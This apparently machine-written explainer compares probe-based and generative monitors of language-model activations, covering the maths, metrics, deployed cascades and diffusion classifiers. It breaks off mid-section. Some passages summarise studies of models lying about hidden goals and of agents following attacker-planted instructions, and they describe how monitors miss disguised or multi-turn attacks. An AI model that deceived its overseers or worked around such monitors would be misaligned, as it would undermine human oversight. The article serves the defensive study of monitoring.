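# Generative versus discriminative classifiers as monitors of model internals

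## Two ways to classify an internal state

A monitor of model internals is a classifier that reads the numbers a neural network computes while it runs and assigns them a label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". A discriminative monitor, usually called a probe when used on language models, maps the numbers directly to a label. A generative monitor models what the numbers look like under each label and picks the label whose model fits them best. Statisticians have compared the two approaches on ordinary data for decades, but the few direct comparisons on the internal states of language models date from 2025 and 2026.

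### States and labels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds one vector of numbers for each token position, called an internal state or activation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) takes this vector from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, at the point where the stream enters a layer. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses two Llama models, whose internal states have 2,048 numbers in the smaller model and 4,096 in the larger.

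The simplest reason to monitor internal states is cost. A developer who wants to catch misuse can have a second language model read every conversation, but that may double the bill. The deployed model already computes its internal states, so obtaining them costs nothing extra. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini.

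A state is a fixed function of the input, so an ideal reader of the whole input can never do worse than an ideal reader of the state, as *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out. Real readers are not ideal, and may find the same information easier to use in the state than in the text. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which introduced probes, compares a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout holds at least as much information, but only the photograph helps someone decide whether to run.

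Gao's argument also assumes a fixed network, but the label sometimes depends on which network produced the text. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) compared two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so the same denial was a lie from that model and true from the other. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts did not reveal which denials were lies, but a probe on the models' internal states separated the lies from the honest denials almost perfectly.

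Building either kind of monitor requires a set of labelled internal states. To get states labelled "deceptive" and "honest", researchers usually instruct the model to behave that way. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* lists pairs of instructions such as "You are an honest AI assistant" and "You are a deceptive AI assistant". The researcher runs the model under each instruction, saves the states, and labels them by the instruction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-examines older probes, including one built from models that were told to be honest or deceptive about the location of cities and then asked "Did you lie?".

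Recent datasets are much larger. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. Models rarely deceive spontaneously, so the team used games, pressure and instructions. About three quarters of the set came from existing conversations, to which the team appended a question like "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. Alfano and colleagues had a language model cut conversations into more than a million chunks and judge each one harmful or harmless. They left a chunk unlabelled when different lines of questioning led the model to different judgments.

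Such labels may not be accurate. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model told to play a liar may be following instructions without trying to make anyone believe something false. They conclude that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception. This problem affects both kinds of monitor equally, since both learn from the same pairs.

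### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Write *a* for a state and *c* for a label. The conditional density p(a|c) describes how states spread out when the label is *c*: it is high where such states are common and low where they are rare. The posterior p(c|a) runs the other way. It is the probability of the label once the state is known, and it is what the user of a monitor wants. Bishop's textbook chapter *Linear Models for Classification* sets out both routes to it. One can model p(c|a) directly, which is the discriminative route, or one can model p(a|c) and convert it with Bayes' rule, which is the generative route:

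p(c|a) = p(a|c) · p(c) / p(a)

Here p(c) is the base rate, or how common the label is before anyone looks at the state. The denominator p(a) is the sum of p(a|c) · p(c) over all the labels being compared, which makes the posteriors add up to one.

As a toy example, suppose a state is a single number. Deceptive states follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) with mean +1 and variance 1, and honest states follow one with mean −1 and variance 1. A state of 0.5 has a density of about 0.352 under "deceptive" and 0.130 under "honest", a ratio of about 2.7. If the two labels are equally common, the posterior probability of "deceptive" is 0.352 / (0.352 + 0.130), or about 0.73.

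The sums are easier in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two posteriors:

log-odds = log [p(a|deceptive) / p(a|honest)] + log [p(deceptive) / p(honest)]

For these two bell curves, the first term equals 2*a*, which is 1 when the state *a* is 0.5. The second term is zero because the base rates are equal, so the log-odds are 1. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), converts log-odds *s* back into a probability, and for *s* = 1 it gives the same 0.73.

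But suppose that only one state in a hundred is deceptive. The second term becomes log(1/99), about −4.6, and the total falls to −3.6, which gives a posterior of about 0.027. The state and its likelihood under each label are the same as before, but a state of 0.5 is not unusual enough for an honest model to outweigh the rarity of deception. The state would have to reach about 2.3 before "deceptive" became the more likely label.

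This matters because researchers tend to balance their training sets, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, even when one label is rare in deployment. A generative monitor keeps the base rate as a separate factor, so its user can swap in a new one. A probe's log-odds include the base rate of its training set. In the toy case, the user can correct this just as easily by subtracting 4.6 from the log-odds, but has to know that the correction is needed.

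### One formula, two fits

The most common probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through the logistic function. With a one-dimensional state, a weight of 2 and a bias of 0, its output at 0.5 is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 0.73. This matches the earlier Gaussian posterior, and the two are equal at every other state too.

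The agreement holds whenever the two densities are Gaussian and share one covariance (the matrix that describes how the numbers in a state vary and move together). Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) show in their lecture notes that the log-odds are then always a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights are the inverse of the covariance times the difference between the two means, here 1 × (1 − (−1)) = 2. The constant includes the base-rate term, so it is 0 at equal base rates and −4.6 at one in a hundred. If the two labels had different variances, the log-odds would gain a squared term and plain logistic regression could no longer match them.

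So whether a monitor is generative or discriminative depends on how it is fitted, not on its formula. Ng and Jordan, in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, use the term "generative-discriminative pair" for two classifiers that share a family of models but are fitted differently. Their first example is the Gaussian classifier and logistic regression.

The generative fit chooses the parameters that make the training states and labels jointly most probable, by maximising the sum of log p(a, c) over all training pairs of state a and label c. For Gaussians, these parameters can be calculated directly, without a search. The best mean for "deceptive" or "honest" is the average of the training states with that label, and the best base rate is that label's share of the training set.

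Logistic regression maximises the sum of log p(c|a) instead. The negative of this sum, averaged over the training states, is the cross-entropy loss that Kramár and colleagues use to train their probes. The loss for each state is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the true label. In the toy case, a state of 0.5 has a loss of 0.31 if it was deceptive and 1.31 if it was honest.

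For a state a and label c, the generative objective log p(a, c) equals the discriminative objective log p(c|a) plus log p(a). Fitting a generative classifier therefore also means modeling how the states are distributed, whether or not that helps to tell the labels apart.

The extra term can hurt when the model of the states is wrong. Suppose that a tenth of the deceptive states move to +9 and everything else stays the same. If the variance stays fixed at 1, the generative fit moves the "deceptive" mean from 1 to 1.8, and the point at which the monitor switches labels shifts from 0 to 0.4. Logistic regression already gives states at +9 a probability near 1 of being deceptive, so they add almost nothing to its loss. Its switching point ends up near 0.05, where the two labels are in fact equally likely. When the model of the states is about right, though, the extra term helps to place the boundary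 by using the overall distribution of the states, so the monitor needs fewer training examples.

A generative fit also gives the density of a state under each label, so we can tell when a state is unlike anything in the training set, which we can't tell from the posterior alone. For example, a state of 10 has a vanishingly small density even under "deceptive", but the posterior probability of "deceptive" is almost exactly 1 because it depends only on the ratio of the two densities. Logistic regression gives the same answer.

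### When the density has no simple formula

Real states have thousands of dimensions and may not form a bell curve under each label, so how well Gaussians model them has to be tested. The alternative is to train a neural network to model the states. The leading methods for this are diffusion and its close relative, flow matching. Both add random noise to real data and train a network to remove it. A network that can do this for every amount of noise has in effect learned the distribution of the data.

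Luo and colleagues applied flow matching to one billion states from Llama models. Each training step takes a real state z₀, draws a vector of pure noise ε, picks a number *t* between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

zₜ = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε

The mixture is the clean state at *t* = 0 and pure noise at *t* = 1. The network is given the mixture and *t*, and is trained to predict ε − z₀, the direction in which the mixture moves as *t* increases. Diffusion networks in the narrower sense often predict the noise ε itself. To generate a new state, one starts from pure noise and takes small steps against the predicted direction until *t* reaches 0.

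The generated states were close to real ones but did not match them fully. For the smaller Llama model, the best network scored 0.53 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real states, while two samples of real states score 0.22 against each other. That network has 3.3 billion parameters, more than the Llama model itself.

Luo and colleagues' networks take no label. They model the states of all text together, so they cannot classify anything by themselves. Turning such a network into a model of p(a|c) requires conditioning it on the label, by supplying the label as an extra input during training. In the toy case, mixing the state 0.5 and a noise value of −1.5 half and half gives −0.5, and the target is −2. The network is not given the original state, so the best it can do is output the average target for mixtures like this one. Halfway along the path, that average is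 −1 for deceptive states and +1 for honest ones, so the label changes the prediction and therefore the size of the error. A diffusion classifier uses the error under each candidate label in place of the density, which such a network does not output directly.

### Measuring a monitor

Every monitor described so far ends in a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the score raises an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases, here honest states, that raise one. The detection rate is the share of positive cases that do. Raising the cut-off lowers both. The toy monitor gives these figures, with the last column assuming that one state in a hundred is deceptive:

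| Alarm when the state exceeds | False-positive rate | Deceptive states caught | Alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16% | 84% | 5% |
| 0.64 | 5% | 64% | 11% |
| 1.33 | 1% | 37% | 27% |
| 2.3 | 0.05% | 10% | 67% |

The last column shows why developers care so much about false positives. When Kramár and colleagues chose the cut-off for their probes, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. For the same reason, a detection rate means little without its false-positive rate. Alfano and colleagues report both. Their probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks at a cut-off that flags at most 5% of harmless validation conversations.

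AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a monitor's performance without requiring a cut-off. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The toy monitor has an AUROC of 0.92. Changing the base rate does not affect AUROC, nor does rescaling the scores in a way that keeps their order.

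That makes AUROC convenient for comparing monitors but a poor guide to how well one will work in use. Gao tested a probe meant to predict whether an AI agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in its data. The AUROC was 0.922, practically the same as in the toy case. But at a cut-off fixed beforehand to allow 5% false alarms, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the attacker's instructions. Part of the gap arises because Gao allowed false alarms on 5% of tasks, with ten attempts at each task, which is stricter than allowing them on 5% of attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt would set off an alarm on 40% of harmless tasks. The rest comes from how the scores are distributed, since a few harmless cases with very high scores barely lower the AUROC but force the cut-off above nearly all the other scores.

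AUROC also depends on both the monitor and the test data. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) scored above 0.99 on synthetic test data that resembled their training data, but averaged about 0.92 across other test sets.

A monitor is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 73% of the states it gives a 73% chance of being deceptive are deceptive. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups predictions into bins by predicted probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average predicted probability and the actual share of positives, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. The toy monitor is perfectly calibrated when half the states are deceptive. If it is used unchanged where only 1% of states are deceptive,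 its AUROC stays at 0.92, but its average predicted probability of deception is 23%, which gives an ECE of about 0.22.

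## The case for trained probes

A developer who monitors a deployed model usually has one narrow question, such as whether a conversation asks for help with a cyberattack, and needs an answer for every conversation. Probes suit this job because they fit only the boundary between the two answers. For states of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters. A Gaussian monitor with a shared covariance produces a rule of the same form, but it requires estimating a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries. A neural network that models the states, like Luo and colleagues', can have billions of parameters. A developer who only wants the boundary has little use for the extra parameters, and errors in them can move the boundary to the wrong place, as the states at +9 did in the toy example.

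Probes also take almost no compute to run. Researchers have used them since 2016, and both Google and Anthropic have now run them on user traffic.

### From states to an alarm

The first choice is which layer to read. Kramár and colleagues use the one halfway through the model. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) compared six layers of a 28-layer Llama model, and its linear probe for harmful prompts did best at layer 12. The probe's F1 score, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision (the share of alarms that are real), was 84.6% at that layer and 82.8% at layer 20. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids the choice by joining the states from all layers into one long vector. Its probe missed about 1.4% of a set of recorded attacks, and more when it read fewer layers.

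A model produces one internal state per token, but the developer wants one score for the whole conversation. The simplest options are to read only the last token or to average over all tokens. Averaging works on short prompts but fails on long ones. Suppose a linear probe gives +5 to each of 50 tokens in a harmful request, and −1 to each of the 100,000 tokens of ordinary code around it. The average is about −1, so the monitor misses the request. Kramár and colleagues hid attacks in very long prompts full of code, and a linear probe with averaging missed 99% of them.

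Taking the highest score instead of the average solves that problem but can cause false alarms on long harmless texts, which have more tokens that might score high. A probe of this kind missed 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise that takes a weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts.

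The next step is to standardise the states by subtracting each number's training-set mean and dividing by its standard deviation. One then minimises the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation. Without standardising, a number that varies on a small scale would need a large weight to have any effect, and the penalty would suppress it merely because of its scale. The penalty is necessary because probes often have more weights than training examples. Kramár and colleagues trained on 3,175 prompts. With so few, many different sets of weights can separate the training data perfectly, and the loss keeps falling as the weights grow without limit. Oldfield and colleagues tried six penalty strengths for their linear probes and kept the one that did best on held-out data.

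The last step is to set the cut-off. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that each classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. If the developer places the cut-off at the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases, the chance that the true false-positive rate is above 5% is 0.95^*m*. Gao calculates that this chance drops below 5% only when *m* reaches 59. Limiting the false-positive rate to 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 cases. The cases also have to resemble those in deployment. In one of Gao's tests, cut-offs meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% and 20%.

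### What each form of probe adds

The linear probe is the baseline, and the other forms relax some of its restrictions, which can reduce error substantially. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a typical training run of the averaging linear probe had a weighted error of 6.4%, compared with 2.5% for the best architecture. Picking the best of 100 training runs helped less, usually reducing the error by less than a percentage point.

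A small multilayer probe passes the state through several layers of weighted sums, with a nonlinear function after each, so its boundary can curve. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a six-layer probe with 12.6 million parameters on the last token's state in Llama 3.1 8B. It runs in under a millisecond. Its F1 was 99.1 on the safety dataset WildJailbreak, without the adversarial prompts, but only 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on AEGIS 2.0. They give no results for a linear probe on the same states, so it is hard to tell how much the extra layers helped.

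Attention pooling changes how the probe combines tokens. It has two learned vectors, *q* and *v*. With *a*ⱼ as the state at token *j*, the score is

score = Σⱼ αⱼ (v · aⱼ), where αⱼ = exp(q · aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · aₖ)

The vector *q* determines how much weight each token gets, and *v* determines whether the token raises or lowers the score. Kramár and colleagues first pass the states through a small multilayer network and use ten such pairs of vectors. They also show how to update the score during generation with running totals, which keeps the computation per token constant. On public datasets about truthfulness, ethics and news, their attention probe's median AUROC was about 0.03 higher than that of logistic regression. Attention doesn't fully solve dilution, because the weights still have to add up to one over the whole prompt. The plain attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks when its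 training data had no long prompts, and adding them increased the computation needed for training 22-fold.

The polynomial probes in *Beyond Linear Probes* keep the averaged state but add products of its coordinates. Suppose honest states cluster around 0 on some axis and deceptive ones lie near both −3 and +3. No single cut-off on that axis separates them, but a cut-off on the squared value does. The log-odds of two Gaussians with different variances also contain a squared term, so a second-order probe can express their boundary without modeling either distribution.

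The difficulty is the number of products. A state in Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers, which gives 28.9 million weights for pairs and 155 billion for triples. Oldfield and colleagues therefore restrict each term to 64 learned directions:

k-th term = Σᵣ λᵣ (uᵣ · a)ᵏ

Here *u*ᵣ is a direction and λᵣ its weight, and each term has its own directions and weights. This reduces every term to 344,128 parameters. The linear probe is trained first and frozen, then each higher-order term is trained on top and frozen in turn, up to the fifth order. The result can be used as five probes, and the monitor can stop as soon as the probability is far enough from 0.5. Since most prompts are easy, the average compute stays close to that of the linear probe.

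The higher-order terms add little on average. Over all prompts, the full polynomial beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 F1 points across four language models. The gains varied more by type of harm, and accuracy on Gemma rose by almost ten points for requests for private information about individuals.

### Probes against language models

Oldfield and colleagues also compared their probes with language models that read the prompt as text. The probes read layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B and were trained on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts labelled harmful or harmless, many of them written to evade safeguards. The test set had about 1,700 more prompts. Three general-purpose models received a short instruction to act as a strict safety classifier and return 0 or 1. The last two rows show guard models, which their developers trained for moderation.

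| Monitor | Parameters | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 5,377 | 86.86 |
| Multilayer probe | 1,382,147 | 88.20 |
| Polynomial probe | 1,381,889 | 88.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | about 8 billion (rough estimate) | 86.63 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | about 8 billion (rough estimate) | 83.24 |
| o3-mini | unknown | 82.03 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.0 billion | 76.85 |
| ShieldGemma | 2.6 billion | 69.90 |

A linear probe with 5,377 parameters effectively tied with GPT-4o mini, since the 0.23-point gap between them amounts to a handful of test prompts. However, the probe's parameter count excludes the 27-billion-parameter model that computes the state it classifies. That exclusion is fair for a developer who already runs the model, but the probe cannot work without it.

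The more serious problem is that the probes were trained on tens of thousands of examples labelled to WildGuardMix's standard, while Oldfield and colleagues point out that they did not fine-tune the language models on this kind of data and made little effort to optimise the instruction. On ToxicChat, which uses a different labelling standard, the linear probe's F1 fell to 46. For example, the probes flagged a request for bikini wallpapers, which is labelled harmless in ToxicChat. The general-purpose models in the table also date from 2024 and early 2025, and are far weaker than current ones. I therefore think the comparison is good evidence that a tiny probe can learn a particular labelling standard, but weak evidence that probes identify harm better than language models do.

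### How much the original computation matters

Probes take little compute to run, and some users also hope that the model's internal states hold traces of why it acted as it did, which a transcript would not reveal. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on four Qwen and Gemma models.

In the main experiment, the researchers asked a model whether the writer of an anecdote from an online forum was in the wrong, and included a hint about which answer the user preferred. They kept the cases where the model gave the hinted answer. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint, which the researchers had checked by running the model without it.

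Their monitors were much more powerful than ordinary probes. Each was an adapter, a small set of extra weights inside the model, which switched on only after the conversation ended and could use the model's computations from the whole conversation. One monitor used the original computations. Three others used computations from the same model processing an altered transcript: a paraphrase, the exact text put into a single message, or the exact conversation with an added system prompt. The researchers trained and tested each monitor on its own set of computations, always with the original behaviour as the label.

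The monitor with the original computations had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, depending on the model. The best of the other monitors was at most 0.014 behind. Even a simple score, the gap between the log-probabilities the model gave its two possible answers, reached 0.92 to 0.96. The original computations helped more in cases where paraphrasing the anecdote changed whether the hint had swayed the model. The simple score did much worse on those cases, by up to 0.275.

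Access to the original run gives a small, consistent advantage, but most of the signal survives without it. All four monitors read the internal states of the same model, so the result does not show that the text alone would do as well. It suggests that much of a probe's value comes from the model having already processed the text into a convenient form, which it does again on a second reading. The researchers do not know what explains the advantage. They tested only one-token answers with no written reasoning, and the advantage could be larger for behaviour that unfolds over a long task.

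### Probes in deployed systems

Google's work on Gemini gives the most detailed error rates. The table compares a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash with the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study. The figures come from test sets meant to differ from the training data, so they are not error rates on live traffic.

| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **False alarms** | | |
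| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Weighted error** | 2.64% | 2.04% |

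Flash is somewhat better overall, mainly because it misses far fewer of the attacks disguised as stories or spread over several turns. The probe is better on several other rows and much cheaper to run, so it makes sense to combine them in a cascade, where the probe classifies the clear cases and passes prompts with middling scores to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either monitor alone, though the error bars are wide.

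Anthropic also uses a cascade. Its Alignment Science blog had reported that using a probe as the first stage cut the computation needed for monitoring more than tenfold without significantly hurting performance. In the later system of Cunningham and colleagues, a linear probe scores every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the two models' scores. The researchers ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Because a false alarm from the probe usually leads to a little extra computation rather than a refusal, the probe's cut-off can be much lower than if it worked alone.

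The probe itself takes very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that reading every layer takes 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the complete system adds about 1% more computation.

The probe has to give a score after each token, but its training labels cover whole exchanges. If an exchange turns harmful after a thousand tokens, ordinary cross-entropy penalises the probe for correctly rating the first thousand as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues average the log-odds over 16 neighbouring tokens and weight the loss at each position by the exponential of that average. A position with an average of +4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one at −4. The loss therefore barely penalises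 low scores on a harmless opening, but heavily penalises a confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

Probes do not do this well on every question, and some raise more false alarms than most developers would accept. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports on probes for errors that language models make when they call external tools. When these probes caught 90% of the errors, they also flagged about 34% of correct calls in models with 70 billion parameters, and 50–60% in models with about 8 billion.

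### The price of a new question

Each question needs its own labelled examples, and the number needed depends on the question. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) reports results for probes trained on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. Probes on Gemma 3 27B for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies came within a few hundredths of their best AUROC with 80 examples. Probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction lost up to 0.21 AUROC when trained on 80 examples instead of 590.

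Whatever the question, roughly 7 to 11 examples of one kind of conversation gave half of the possible improvement on that kind. But training on one kind helped less with other kinds when the question was about instruction following. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds. For instruction following, the figure was 0.80, and only 0.59 on real conversations. A reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing without reason, contradicting a document or embellishing a text, and examples of one failure teach a probe little about the others. A developer therefore has to think of the kinds of failure in advance and collect examples of each.

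Adding another linear probe on the same state takes only a few thousand more multiplications per token, so a developer could easily run hundreds of them. But each could distinguish only the classes in its training labels. BeaverTails sorts harm into 14 categories and AEGIS 2.0 into 12, but Khatri and colleagues merged them all into "harmful" and "harmless" before training. If their probe flags a prompt, its score does not indicate whether the prompt concerns violence or self-harm. To find out, the developer would have to go back to the labels and train another probe, whose possible outputs would also be fixed in advance.

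## The case for scoring how well each label explains the state

A generative monitor takes the label as an input, so a new question may not require more labelling and training. If the label is text, a developer can switch from "toxic" to "threatens a named person" by typing the new label, provided the monitor has learned which states go with such words.

Two other arguments favour the generative approach. A probe can base its answer on one direction in the state and ignore the rest. Because a generative monitor has to predict every number in the state, evidence that a probe would ignore can still count against a label. A state can also score poorly under every label, as the state of 10 did in the toy example, which would warn the user that the right label may be missing from the list. Researchers first explored these ideas at scale with images.

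### Diffusion classifiers for images

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, classified images with Stable Diffusion 2.0, a public model that generates pictures from captions. Its developers had trained it only to remove noise from captioned images. To decide whether a photograph *x* shows a Samoyed or a Great Pyrenees, two similar white dogs, the algorithm works as follows:

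1. Pick a random noise level *t* and a random noise vector ε.
2. Mix the image with the noise: xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε. The number ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise level rises.
3. Give the network the noisy image and the caption for one label, and record the squared distance between the noise it predicts and the true ε.
4. Do the same for every other label, using the same noisy image.
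5. Repeat with new noise levels and noise vectors, average the errors for each label, and pick the label with the lowest average.

The error is useful because of its link to the density p(x|c). A diffusion model defines this density as a sum over all the sequences of noisy images that could lead to *x*, which is far too many to add up. Training therefore uses a lower bound on log p(x|c), called the evidence lower bound. The model treats each noise-removal step as Gaussian, and the logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus a scaled squared distance. The bound therefore becomes

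log p(x|c) ≥ constant − average over ε of Σₜ wₜ ‖ε − predicted noise(xₜ, c)‖²

plus a small term for the last step. A label that reduces the prediction error raises the bound. Li and colleagues drop the small term, set every weight *w*ₜ to 1, and put the negative average error into Bayes' rule in place of log p(x|c).

The toy monitor from earlier, with deceptive states around +1 and honest ones around −1, shows exactly how prediction error relates to likelihood. Suppose an ideal network is given half-and-half mixtures of a state *a* and noise ε, and predicts ε − a, the flow-matching target. Its average squared error is 1 + (a − μ)², where μ is the mean for the label. For a state of 0.5, that is 1.25 under "deceptive" and 3.25 under "honest". The gap of 2 is twice the log-likelihood ratio, which was 1. At other noise levels the gap is a different multiple of that log ratio, so the weights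 given to different noise levels affect how confident the classifier appears.

The weights also affect accuracy in real diffusion models. Li and colleagues tested both versions on a network trained to generate images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. Equal weights gave 79.1% accuracy, while the correctly weighted bound gave 74.0%, even though it is closer to the likelihood.

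Reusing the noise in step 4 makes the method practical. Li and colleagues found that the error for a fixed caption varied wildly between noise vectors, but the difference in error between two captions was much steadier. Suppose each toy state has 1,000 extra numbers that follow the same bell curve under both labels. If each label had its own noise, these numbers would add random variation to the gap with a standard deviation of about 110, and averaging that down to 1 would take about 12,000 draws. Sharing the noise makes their error the same under both labels, so it cancels out. The remaining standard deviation is 4, which takes only 16 draws to average down to 1.

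### What the image classifiers achieved

Li and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on Stable Diffusion's internal features, using each dataset's labelled training images. This classifier is the closest thing in their experiments to a probe. The last two columns in the table show results for versions of CLIP, a discriminative model trained to match images with their captions.

| Dataset | Diffusion classifier | Trained on internal features | CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
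| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 75.6% | 97.3% |
| Pets | 87.3% | 75.9% | 85.4% | 94.6% |
| Food | 77.7% | 73.0% | 81.1% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet | 61.4% | 56.6% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| Aircraft | 26.4% | 35.2% | 19.3% | 42.3% |

The diffusion classifier beat the classifier trained on internal features on six of the eight datasets tested, without using any of their labels. But CLIP also accepts labels as text, so this flexibility is not unique to generative models, and the larger version of CLIP won on all eight datasets. These comparisons are uneven because the models learned from different data.

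When trained on the same images, the two approaches had similar accuracy. The generative classifier scored 79.1% on ImageNet, between two discriminative networks, ResNet-101 (77.7%) and ViT-B/16 (81.2%).

The best evidence that generative scoring uses more of the input comes from Winoground, a test with pairs of captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". A classifier that only detects which objects are present cannot distinguish the two captions. The diffusion classifier matched both captions in a pair correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with 33.0% for OpenCLIP and 25% for guessing. Stable Diffusion, the model behind the diffusion classifier, uses the same text encoder as OpenCLIP, so Li and colleagues attribute the gain to how Stable Diffusion connects the words to the image.

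Later researchers have made diffusion classifiers more resistant to adversarial inputs. The compute they need remains a drawback, since every extra label needs its own predictions.

### A model of a billion unlabelled states

Luo and colleagues brought diffusion to language-model states with the flow-matching network described earlier, which they call the Generative Latent Prior. For the smaller Llama model, they trained versions with 0.5, 0.9, 1.7 and 3.3 billion parameters. The training loss fell smoothly with compute *C*, counted in arithmetic operations:

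L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169)

The 0.52 is an estimated floor on the loss, which no network can bring to zero because the same mixture can arise from many combinations of state and noise. The second term halves with every 60-fold increase in compute. Training the largest version took about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, for which the formula gives a loss of 0.76. Luo and colleagues trained every version on a single GPU, and the longest run took less than six days.

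To test how much of a state such a network captures, they mixed states from the larger Llama model half and half with noise, used the network to rebuild them in 20 steps, and put them back into the running model. This raised Llama's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for states rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder, a common tool that describes each state as a combination of a few learned directions. The network has therefore learned much of what Llama uses in its states, without anyone specifying what it should learn.

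But the network takes no label as input, so its error is the same for "toxic" and "non-toxic" and can't be used to rank them. Luo and colleagues did use the network for classification, but by training probes on its internal states, fitting logistic regression to single numbers inside it. Over 113 yes-or-no tasks, this gave an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for single neurons in Llama itself.

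### UniSteer and labels in words

In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add the missing input, a text description of the state. They trained a separate flow-matching network for each of three language models (Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen2.5 7B). Each network receives the mixture, the noise level, the state's layer and token position, and the description, which a frozen embedding model turns into vectors.

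Shi and colleagues trained the network on about 270,000 examples from public datasets on personality traits, helpfulness, harmlessness, specific concepts and formatting rules. They turned each dataset's labels into short phrases like "Be evil." When an example had several requirements, they combined these into one description. They left the description out of some examples, so the network also learned to predict without one.

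The main purpose of UniSteer is steering, or changing a model's behaviour by editing its states. It moves a state part of the way towards noise under one description, brings it back under another, and inserts the result into the running model. Classification uses the same machinery, but with the same description in both directions. Keeping the convention that *t* = 0 is the clean state and *t* = 1 is pure noise (Shi and colleagues number time the other way round), the procedure for each candidate label *c* is:

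1. Start at the state *a* and follow the predicted velocity under *c* up to some intermediate noise level. This is called inversion.
2. Follow the velocity under the same *c* back to *t* = 0, which gives a reconstructed state ã(c).
3. Compute the reconstruction score E(c) = ‖a − ã(c)‖².

The classifier chooses the label with the lowest score. Another method uses an activation reconstructor, a language model trained to rebuild a state directly from a description.

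Shi and colleagues tested the classifier on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements for testing implicit hate speech detection. One candidate label described toxic content and the other described non-toxic content. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then AUROC.

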